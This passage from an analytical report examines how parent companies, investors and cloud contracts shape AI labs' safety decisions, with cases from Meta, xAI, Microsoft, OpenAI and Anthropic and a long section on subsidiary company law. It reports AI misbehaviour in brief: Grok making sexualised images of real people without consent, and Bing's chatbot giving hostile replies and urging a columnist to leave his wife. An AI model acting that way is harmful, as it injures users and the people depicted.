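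Ownership helps explain why the 2014 promise gave DeepMind's staff so little protection. Google made the promise to the founders of a company it was about to buy, and after the purchase only Google could enforce it. An independent DeepMind might have signed the same agreement, as OpenAI did, but its own directors would have had to decide to do so.

Some London staff responded by trying to form a union in May 2026. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Google told Nolan the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith. A recognised union could bargain over working conditions and might protect people who object to a project, but it wouldn't by itself give them a say over contracts or releases.

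### Meta's rules for chats with minors

The pressure at Google is mostly about release dates. Companion chatbots create a different problem, because a safeguard that ends a conversation also reduces the time people spend in the app. Meta builds its chatbots in a division of the company. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so staff who lose an argument with him have no one else to appeal to.

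The best evidence is an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, extracts of which Reuters published in August 2025. It set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

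Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted that its enforcement had been inconsistent. Several departments, including policy and legal, had approved the rules, so one employee's carelessness can't explain them. Approval by policy and legal also suggests that reviewers outside the product team aren't necessarily stricter. The document gives no commercial reason for the rules.

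#### The court documents

Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots before the rulebook leaked, according to internal messages from early 2024. The messages became public in January 2026 in a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general brought against Meta over child safety on its platforms. Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that offering adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors was neither advisable nor defensible. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted looser limits on companions than staff had proposed. In March, an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

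Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. It said the same records showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. One message does describe him as wanting to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how far the limits should go and whether parents should be able to turn the chatbots off.

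These messages are stronger evidence than an interview given years later, because employees wrote them at the time. But they are still second-hand on the most important point, what Zuckerberg had decided, and a manager who wants to end an argument can exaggerate the chief executive's views.

Most of the evidence for a commercial motive comes from anonymous sources. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbots and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on that claim. Zuckerberg's best-known usage goal came too late to have caused the decisions described in the messages. In January 2025, almost a year after the messages, he told investors that he expected an AI assistant to reach more than a billion people that year, and that it would be Meta's. Meta may well have had earlier goals that it didn't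 publish.

Of the three companies' cases, Meta's comes closest to showing that a decision changed. Records from the time show that safety staff proposed a control and somebody above them refused it, but no known document gives usage as the reason. Meta announced parental controls in October 2025. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico trial was due to begin, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta could evidently have offered the controls earlier.

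### xAI's limits on sexual images

xAI's chatbot, Grok, can generate and edit images, and it is built into X, the social network that xAI also owns. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and it often did so in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It had checked a sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result, so the totals are approximate.

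xAI tightened the limits in steps:

1. In early January 2026 Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards".
2. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, but it kept the tool available to those who paid.
3. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well.

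By the third step, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and said it refused illegal requests.

The new limits were incomplete. Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, and often told it that the person hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, though with so few requests some of the drop could be chance. By then, Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images. xAI sent Reuters the message "Legacy Media Lies", its standard reply to journalists.

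Former employees and others who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post linked Grok's weak limits on sexual images to a usage goal. They said Musk had promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which counts how long people spend talking to Grok, and that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. No published document confirms the link. Musk has also long objected to what he regards as censorship, so he might have wanted loose limits even without a usage goal.

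SpaceX bought xAI nearly three weeks after the main restriction, so the purchase can't explain it. The purchase is also a poor test of a new parent's influence because Musk ran both companies. A better test would compare responses to the same requests before and after the purchase, but Reuters ran both of its tests in January.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, is a safety assessment of a newer model. It covers malicious use and loss of control and, separately, weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Its introduction doesn't list sexual images of real people as a separate risk, although such images had caused xAI's biggest safety scandal three months earlier.

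## Investors that also supply computing and sell the models

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so he can overrule its safety staff. Microsoft doesn't have that power over OpenAI's staff, and Amazon and Google don't have it over Anthropic's. But they can apply pressure in other ways, because they supply computing power, take a share of the revenue and sell the models to their own customers. Microsoft has also launched an OpenAI model before OpenAI did.

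A cloud company can gain more from a model launch than its shareholding suggests. In an invented example, a business spends $100 on a lab's model through a cloud company's marketplace. The cloud company keeps a $10 fee, and the lab spends $40 of the rest on computing from the same company. The cloud company therefore receives $50 of the customer's $100, even if it owns no shares in the lab.

If the lab postpones a launch, the cloud company loses sales too. It could respond by delivering new computers to another customer first, promoting a rival's model, or offering less in the next funding round, and it doesn't need a vote for any of these. It could also support safety by refusing to sell a model that hadn't passed agreed tests.

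### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud supplier. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest billions more over several years. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports have put at 20%. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft got little formal power in return. It had no place on OpenAI's board until after the directors briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, when it took a non-voting observer seat. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

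One contract term gave Microsoft a direct say over an OpenAI safety promise. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any other developer that came close to building AGI safely first. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, made this his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, according to his notes as described by Tech Brew. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with such a developer.

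Large investors often want a veto over mergers, so Microsoft may not have been thinking about safety. But the veto meant that OpenAI could keep its promise only if Microsoft agreed, and Microsoft stood to lose money if OpenAI kept it. Amodei now runs a competitor, and the notes are his own version of events. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever tried to invoke the clause, so nobody knows whether Microsoft would have blocked it.

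### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Microsoft (2023) described it to the British government ahead of an international summit on AI safety. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before release or use in a product. Microsoft said the process began in 2021 and that the companies had used it for several models, including GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

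Both companies were represented on the board. The New York Times, which reported on it in 2024, and TechCrunch's coverage of a later trial do not name its members or explain what happened if the two sides disagreed. If a release could go ahead after a tie, the board could only advise.

A joint board has one advantage over a lab's internal review, which is that a second company with its own reputation to protect has to agree. The weakness of the board with Microsoft was that Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to use the models. The board couldn't physically stop Microsoft from running a model, so it depended on Microsoft to submit its plans.

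Accounts differ somewhat on how strict the joint board was. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said that safety measures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a time when the board did hold something back. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

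### The GPT-4 test in India

Kokotajlo made the best-known allegation about the board in June 2024, in a New York Times article that NZ Herald reprinted. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Others had told him that Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

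Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

In a later version of the article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), the newspaper wrote that Shaw had "initially denied" the claims. By then, Microsoft had acknowledged that Bing ran small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

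In April 2026, the New Yorker reported, after more than 100 interviews, that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account, in which the safety board learned of the test only from complaints. Perhaps someone else at OpenAI knew first and didn't tell the board.

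#### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

The test came up again in May 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its original mission. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think that model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because OpenAI would need reliable safety processes as the technology became more powerful.

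OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's company, xAI. She also accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of money. TechCrunch doesn't mention any challenge to what she said about India. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, told the court that a company has to carry out any safety review its rules require.

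Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board couldn't trust the information it was getting. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board really oversaw the business. The India test was one of the directors' concerns. Altman hadn't told them about it, so they had no chance to object, even though they had formal authority over the company.

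The India test is unusually good evidence on one of the four links needed to show influence, because Microsoft had agreed to a review and then ran the test without one. There is much less evidence about why it skipped the review. Search companies routinely run small experiments on their users, and the team in charge may not have considered this one a release, or may not have known that a review was required. No published message shows anybody at Microsoft skipping the review to meet a deadline. It is also unclear why the board did nothing afterwards. It may have judged the model acceptable, or its members from OpenAI may have been unwilling to confront the company that supplied all their computing.

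### The launch of Bing's chatbot

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to a limited number of users. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until five weeks later, on 14 March. Microsoft confirmed that day that Bing used GPT-4, and OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly with the Bing chatbot because it might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers (Warren, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*). Within days of the launch, some users were getting hostile replies, and in a long conversation the chatbot urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, then gradually relaxed the limits.

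Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry. On launch day it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". The executives who decided on the launch announced the commercial goal themselves, so there is little doubt that they felt pressure to meet it.

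Microsoft argued that some faults would appear only in public use. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people." His argument had some merit, because the oddest replies came in very long conversations that testers may not have tried. But Microsoft could have learned much the same with less risk by starting with the five-question limit and raising it as the results came in.

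If Shaw is right that a predecessor of the joint board approved the launch, OpenAI's representatives presumably accepted a release that others at OpenAI had warned against. OpenAI kept GPT-4 out of ChatGPT until March, but that did little good because people could already use the model in Bing.

### What Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have limited formal power over Anthropic despite the size of their investments. Their shares generally carry no votes, and court papers that the New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google had no board seat and no right to observe board meetings.

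The investors also agreed to limits on the size of their stakes, 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, but each can waive its own limit, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Amazon's projected stake after the November listing was already over its limit, at 14.7%. It could reach 23.8% if Amazon converted all its remaining loans into shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The extra shares would bring Amazon more profit but no votes. They would generally gain votes only if Amazon sold them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

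#### Google's revenue targets

The $30 billion of Google funding that contracts link to revenue targets is less of a threat than the total suggests. Google had already paid about $10 billion of it for shares under a March 2026 agreement. Anthropic could request up to $20 billion more until December 2030, but Zinner notes that this amount would fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the listing. Google committed $10 billion to such a purchase, so perhaps only $10 billion is left for Anthropic to request.

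Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the targets, but Anthropic says it has exceeded them so far. The targets are based on revenue over the previous twelve months, which a short delay in releasing a model would hardly change. For example, if a delay cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales, a $40 billion annual total would fall by only 2.5%. A quarterly target would put far more pressure on Anthropic to release a model on schedule.

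Amazon's further funding of up to $15 billion comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. This condition should put even less pressure on safety testing, because Anthropic can meet it without releasing anything.

#### Sales through the investors' marketplaces

Anthropic generally signs its own contract with customers who buy Claude, its family of models, through a cloud marketplace, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). If a cloud company stopped carrying Claude, Anthropic would therefore still know who the customers were and could try to sell to them directly. The loss would still hurt Anthropic, because the marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue. Nobody has publicly reported a cloud company using this leverage to hurry an Anthropic release.

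### Anthropic's computing commitments

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) had earlier counted up to $750 billion in the original filing, and Mowshowitz had put the total at roughly $800 billion.

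These totals include both payments that Anthropic must make and payments that it can avoid. The table lists the four largest cloud agreements. The minimum payment figures come from Sean, and the dates and exit terms come from Zinner.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
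| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up less than a third of the $895 billion. Anthropic also has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chipmaker Broadcom, which will lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. Rijo found that the loans carry 9% interest, rising to 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

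The SpaceXAI agreements are the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but they are also the least secure, because SpaceXAI can cancel on 90 days' notice too and Musk, who controls it, has a competing model to sell. Anthropic expected to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026, when SpaceXAI was due to have delivered all the computing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. If Musk ended the deal, Anthropic would save the payments but would have three months to replace a large amount of computing.

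### Pressure from fixed bills

Fixed computing bills make it more expensive for a lab to delay a model. Suppose a delay for more testing would lose a lab $1 billion in sales, and serving those customers would have taken $500 million of computing. A lab that pays only for the computing it uses would be $500 million worse off, while a lab that has to pay for the computing anyway would be $1 billion worse off.

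| | Lab pays only for what it uses | Lab owes a fixed amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales lost | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Computing costs saved | $500 million | None |
| Cost of the delay | $500 million | $1 billion |

The delay costs the second lab twice as much, although no investor has asked it to hurry. If Anthropic spread its three minimum commitments evenly over the remaining years, it would pay about $37 billion a year, more than half of its annualized third-quarter revenue. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

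Fixed payments may also make the investors less impatient. Google and Amazon receive their minimum payments whether or not Anthropic launches a model on time, so a delay costs them less than it would if Anthropic paid by use. They would still lose money if Anthropic became unable to pay, but most of the risk of a slow year has moved to Anthropic, and its finance department now has the strongest reason to want an early launch.

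The second lab in the table can run safety tests on its idle machines at almost no extra cost, which weakens this pressure. The first lab can't do this because it doesn't buy the spare computing. Anthropic could do it fairly easily, because it manages its computing as one pool and about 80% of its computing spending went to research and development in the first half of 2026.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. That cash could cover the three minimums for about three and a half years without any revenue, even before the listing raised more. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model by a few months. A long fall in sales would be harder to withstand, especially once the other commitments fell due. The third quarter was a mild example of financial strain, when Anthropic made an operating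 loss of $567 million and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts.

Finally, Anthropic chose these commitments because it expected to grow quickly, and a company with that plan would want to release models quickly even if it rented computers by the hour. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too, which competition alone could explain. Still, the commitments make it harder to slow down later, because a future chief executive would have to keep paying for them.

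There is a strong case that fixed computing bills create revenue pressure even when a company has no parent. There is no public evidence yet that these bills have changed a safety decision, and no known document shows Anthropic shortening a test or releasing a model earlier to pay for computing.

### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, using documents it ordered the five companies to provide. In January 2025, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received significant rights to equity and revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to control certain decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also got sensitive technical and business information that others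 couldn't see. FTC staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a lab to change supplier. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and their study did not examine safety.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether each partnership amounted to a merger. Its lowest threshold for a merger is "material influence", the ability to affect another company's commercial policy without controlling it.

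| Partnership | Decision | What the CMA concluded about influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | It left the question open, because Anthropic's British business was too small for a merger review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but had not moved from there to control |

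The CMA's decision on Microsoft is the most relevant to safety. The CMA found that an investor with no vote on the board could affect a company's commercial policy, which normally includes the timing of product launches. It didn't examine whether Microsoft had ever affected the timing of a particular release.

The CMA's finding on Google is probably out of date, because it came before Anthropic committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and before Google promised funding tied to revenue. These terms may still fall short of material influence, but they give Anthropic much more reason to consider Google's wishes than it had in 2024.

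Merger law also doesn't address the problem that arose in India. The authorities asked whether an investor could steer the lab's decisions, but Microsoft didn't need to change OpenAI's decision because it had the model and could use it without OpenAI's approval.

### Whether several investors give more freedom

Anthropic has three large cloud suppliers, while OpenAI for years had only Microsoft. When the CMA closed its case, it noted that OpenAI had recently come to rely less on Microsoft for computing, which counted against a finding of control. Anthropic's suppliers also compete with one another, so Amazon could lose business to Google if it tried to force Anthropic to release a model early.

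That freedom is limited, even with several suppliers, because Google accounts for 44% of the minimum payments to the three cloud providers and Amazon for 40%, and other companies may have little spare capacity when Anthropic needs it. Anthropic also can't punish a demanding supplier by moving its business elsewhere, since it would still owe that supplier the minimum.

Having several investors helps Anthropic most when they want different things. If Google and Amazon each wanted a model launched first on their own cloud, Anthropic could refuse both. But the investors are likely to agree on whether to launch soon or keep testing, because they all own shares that rise in value as Anthropic grows and all earn fees when its models sell. The chip companies that joined the November share sale, including Nvidia with $10 billion, have much the same interest. Adding another such investor makes Anthropic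 less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't add anyone who gains from a delay.

Having more partners can also mean that more companies could release a model too early. OpenAI had one partner with a licence to its models, Microsoft, which skipped the safety review. Nobody has reported a similar incident with Amazon or Google and an Anthropic model, but that is weak evidence that none has happened, because Microsoft's test stayed out of the news for more than a year. A lab could reduce the risk by writing licences that let partners use a new model, even in a small test, only after the safety review has ended.

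## What company law requires of parents and subsidiaries

Company law requires the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to serve its parent, so Amazon can direct Zoox without a contract. Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models, by contrast, come from a contract between two independent companies. Each American state has its own company law, and Delaware's matters most because many large companies register there, including Alphabet, Amazon and GM. SpaceX, xAI's parent, moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors.

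### Whom a subsidiary's directors serve

The leading Delaware case is *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988). Panhandle, a gas pipeline company, owned all of Anadarko, an oil and gas producer. In August 1986, Panhandle decided to give Anadarko's shares to its own shareholders on 1 October. The day before, Anadarko's board met to vote on changes to its contracts with Panhandle. Anadarko later alleged that one change made it accept less than ten cents on the dollar for debts Panhandle owed it.

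Anadarko's general counsel warned the directors that approving unfair contracts would breach their duty to the company's future shareholders. The board approved the contracts anyway, by three votes to two. The three directors who voted in favour all ran Panhandle or its other subsidiaries. They then resigned, a new board cancelled the contracts, and Anadarko sued.

Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for Panhandle. Justice Walsh wrote that until the shares changed hands, Anadarko's directors had to manage the company only "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders".

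A wholly owned subsidiary's board does not by itself protect safety decisions from the parent's commercial targets. A director of Amazon's subsidiary Zoox could vote to delay a launch and argue that a fatal crash would hurt Amazon. But if Amazon had considered that risk and still wanted the launch, the director would have no separate duty to Zoox's passengers to weigh against Amazon's wishes. Amazon could also replace the director. A director can always refuse to approve an illegal launch, because a director's duty to the parent doesn't excuse breaking the law.

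### Minority shareholders and public benefit purposes

A subsidiary's directors have wider duties when it has outside shareholders. The oil company ARCO owned about 80% of ARCO Chemical when another company agreed to buy the chemical business. A minority shareholder sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that ARCO Chemical's board had to judge independently whether the sale gave all shareholders the best value, according to LexPlug's *McMullin v. Beran*. The directors had this duty even though most of them were current or former ARCO executives.

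GM owned the same share of Cruise, but Cruise was a limited liability company. Delaware lets the owners of such a company reduce or remove directors' duties by contract, so Honda and Microsoft may have had only the protection they negotiated.

A parent that makes a one-sided deal with a partly owned subsidiary may have to prove in court that the deal was fair. Since 2025, Delaware has let parents avoid having to do so in most deals if independent directors or the outside shareholders approve. The rule protects outside shareholders' financial interests, so they could complain if GM bought Cruise's technology too cheaply, but not about a risky launch that everybody expected to be profitable. They might even want the launch sooner than the parent does.

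A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose, and the interests of people whom the company affects, alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both take this form. It gives directors a legal defence if they delay a profitable model for safety's sake. It doesn't oblige them to delay, because they decide how to balance the different interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. A wholly owned subsidiary with a public benefit purpose would therefore have just one possible plaintiff, its parent. (OpenAI has also accepted safety conditions in agreements with Delaware and California.)

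### The duty to monitor safety

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company. This is called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. A later case involving an ice cream maker gave such claims more force.

In 2015 an outbreak of the bacterium listeria killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell ice cream. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Its managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings didn't mention them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

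Directors must make a good faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the risks most central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Blue Bell's directors cited the company's safety manuals, the audits it paid for and regular government inspections. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that none of this showed the board had tried to keep itself informed, and the court let the lawsuit continue.

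A Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing everyone on board, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed them down. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Its audit committee handled risk, but the shareholders alleged that it never mentioned 737 MAX safety between the aircraft's development and its grounding, and that the directors had put rapid production and profit first.

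Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to go ahead and dismissed the claim against Boeing's executives. At that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' detailed allegations were true. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, so there was never a trial on whether the pressure to produce had led the board to neglect safety. The money belonged to Boeing because shareholders bring this kind of claim on the company's behalf, and the victims' families had to sue separately.

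#### Why these claims usually fail

Courts have repeatedly described the Caremark claim as possibly the hardest in company law to win. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, so directors who were only careless aren't liable. Shareholders also need detailed facts before the case properly starts, and usually have to get them from the company's own minutes.

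Most claims fail because the board had some reporting system, even a poor one. Strine cited a case against GM's directors over a defect that had killed and injured customers. A judge dismissed it in 2015 because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board and the shareholders were arguing only for a better one.

The same defence would probably have helped GM's directors after the Cruise crash, because Cruise routinely reported major incidents to GM. A shareholder would have had to show that GM's own board received no information about Cruise's safety or knowingly ignored a warning.

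How the duty applies to a parent with many businesses is less clear. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, so food safety was clearly central. The company in that case was a holding company that owned 69.6% of the ice cream maker and had no other business, and the courts treated the two as one. Alphabet, by contrast, earns most of its money from advertising, so its directors could argue that the safety of Waymo's cars isn't central to Alphabet as a whole. Waymo's own directors would find that argument much harder to make.

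Directors who follow these rulings will receive safety reports, but they don't have to choose the safer option. If they read that a launch carries a 3% chance of a serious accident and approve it for the revenue, courts will normally treat that as a business judgment, provided the launch is legal. The duty helps safety mainly by making it harder for a board to stay ignorant of the risks. It also creates minutes and reports that could later help investigators determine whether a commercial target influenced a decision.

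### Limited liability

A shareholder normally can't lose more than the money it has put into a company. This applies to parents too, so people harmed by a subsidiary can usually claim only the subsidiary's assets and insurance. Courts make exceptions, for example when the parent caused the harm itself or used the subsidiary as a sham.

Suppose a subsidiary has $300 million in assets and no insurance. It could spend $10 million on extra tests that would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The tests would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so they are worth doing. But the parent can lose only the $300 million, so the tests are worth $6 million to it, and it would skip them if it cared only about money.

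Limited liability makes no difference when the subsidiary can pay for an accident itself, as with the Cruise crash. It also doesn't protect a parent from damage to its reputation or the loss of everything it has invested. It would matter more in a disaster that cost more than the whole AI unit was worth, such as an attack with a weapon that a model had helped to design. Google has no such protection for Google DeepMind, because it is a division. Amazon and Google have the usual shareholder's protection for their stakes in Anthropic.

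#### What happened when parents gained more protection

The best evidence on how parents respond to limited liability comes from the law on toxic waste. Under Superfund, a 1980 law, the American government can make companies pay to clean up polluted sites. Cleaning up the worst sites costs about $43 million each on average. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made parents pay for the cleanups of insolvent subsidiaries that they controlled, or merely had the power to control. Other courts used a narrower test. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court imposed a narrow test nationwide, under which a parent counts as an operator of a polluting site only if it helps to run the site directly.

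The ruling therefore increased parents' protection in some regions and changed little in others. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared subsidiaries' plants in both kinds of region before and after the decision. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 such plants each. They compared each plant with others that had the same parent and with others that used the same chemicals, so a badly run parent or a change in one chemical's use is less likely to explain the result.

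In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. These plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care.

Consistent with the theory, the increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where a parent was most likely to face a bill that the subsidiary couldn't pay. It was also larger at plants with listed parents, and it came mainly from companies whose executives were paid more when the company's shares were riskier. Limited liability and executive pay may therefore reinforce each other.

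Another change in the affected regions at the same time could explain the result, but only if it affected plants with the same parent differently. The effect is also modest, perhaps because plants still had to obey other environmental laws. The percentages don't carry over to AI, but they show that parents' legal protection can affect precautions inside a subsidiary even when its production targets stay the same.

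A later study found a much larger difference. Each extra layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies may put plants that are already their dirtiest under extra layers.

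### When supervision makes a parent liable

A parent can lose some of its legal protection by becoming closely involved in its subsidiary's safety. The best-known British case involved Vedanta, a London mining company whose Zambian subsidiary ran the Nchanga copper mine. In a lawsuit in England, 1,826 people living near the mine alleged that it had poisoned the rivers they used for drinking and farming.

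Vedanta argued that a parent owed these people no duty. Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) recounts that Britain's Supreme Court disagreed in April 2019 and let the case continue. Under the test quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to control it but no duty to do so. The parent may take on a duty to outsiders if it actively enforces safety policies at the subsidiary through training and supervision, or if it publicly claims to supervise the subsidiary, even when it doesn't.

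According to *Managing risk in multinationals*, by Brady, Haddad and Whitney, the claimants' evidence included Vedanta's own sustainability report and an agreement under which it provided management services to the mine. The court decided only that the case could proceed in England. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no judge ruled on whether it had owed the villagers a duty.

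Robert McCorquodale, a lawyer who represented two groups supporting the villagers' position, warned that some parents might respond by not setting safety standards for their subsidiaries. *Bestfoods* creates a similar incentive in the United States, because a parent that stays out of a plant's daily operations is less likely to have to pay for cleanup.

GM faced this kind of choice with Cruise, because the more closely it supervised the testing of Cruise's cars, the easier it would have been for an injured person to argue that GM shared the blame. The Quinn Emanuel report's footnote on Cruise's independence would help GM's lawyers in such a case. There is no public evidence that GM kept its distance for this reason, and it did eventually press Cruise to disclose the dragging.

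The legal risk of supervising a subsidiary is probably smaller than it looks, because good supervision also prevents accidents. A parent that expects supervision to prevent most of the harm may save money even if it has to pay for the rest. But its lawyers may give more weight to the lawsuits they can foresee than to the accidents that supervision would prevent. Lawmakers could reduce this disincentive to supervise by making parents liable whether or not they supervise, or by giving parents that supervise carefully a defence.

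### How newer AI and vehicle laws treat corporate groups

Newer laws set specific safety duties for AI developers and robotaxi companies, so enforcement depends less on shareholders suing directors. These laws differ in how much they take the parent company into account.

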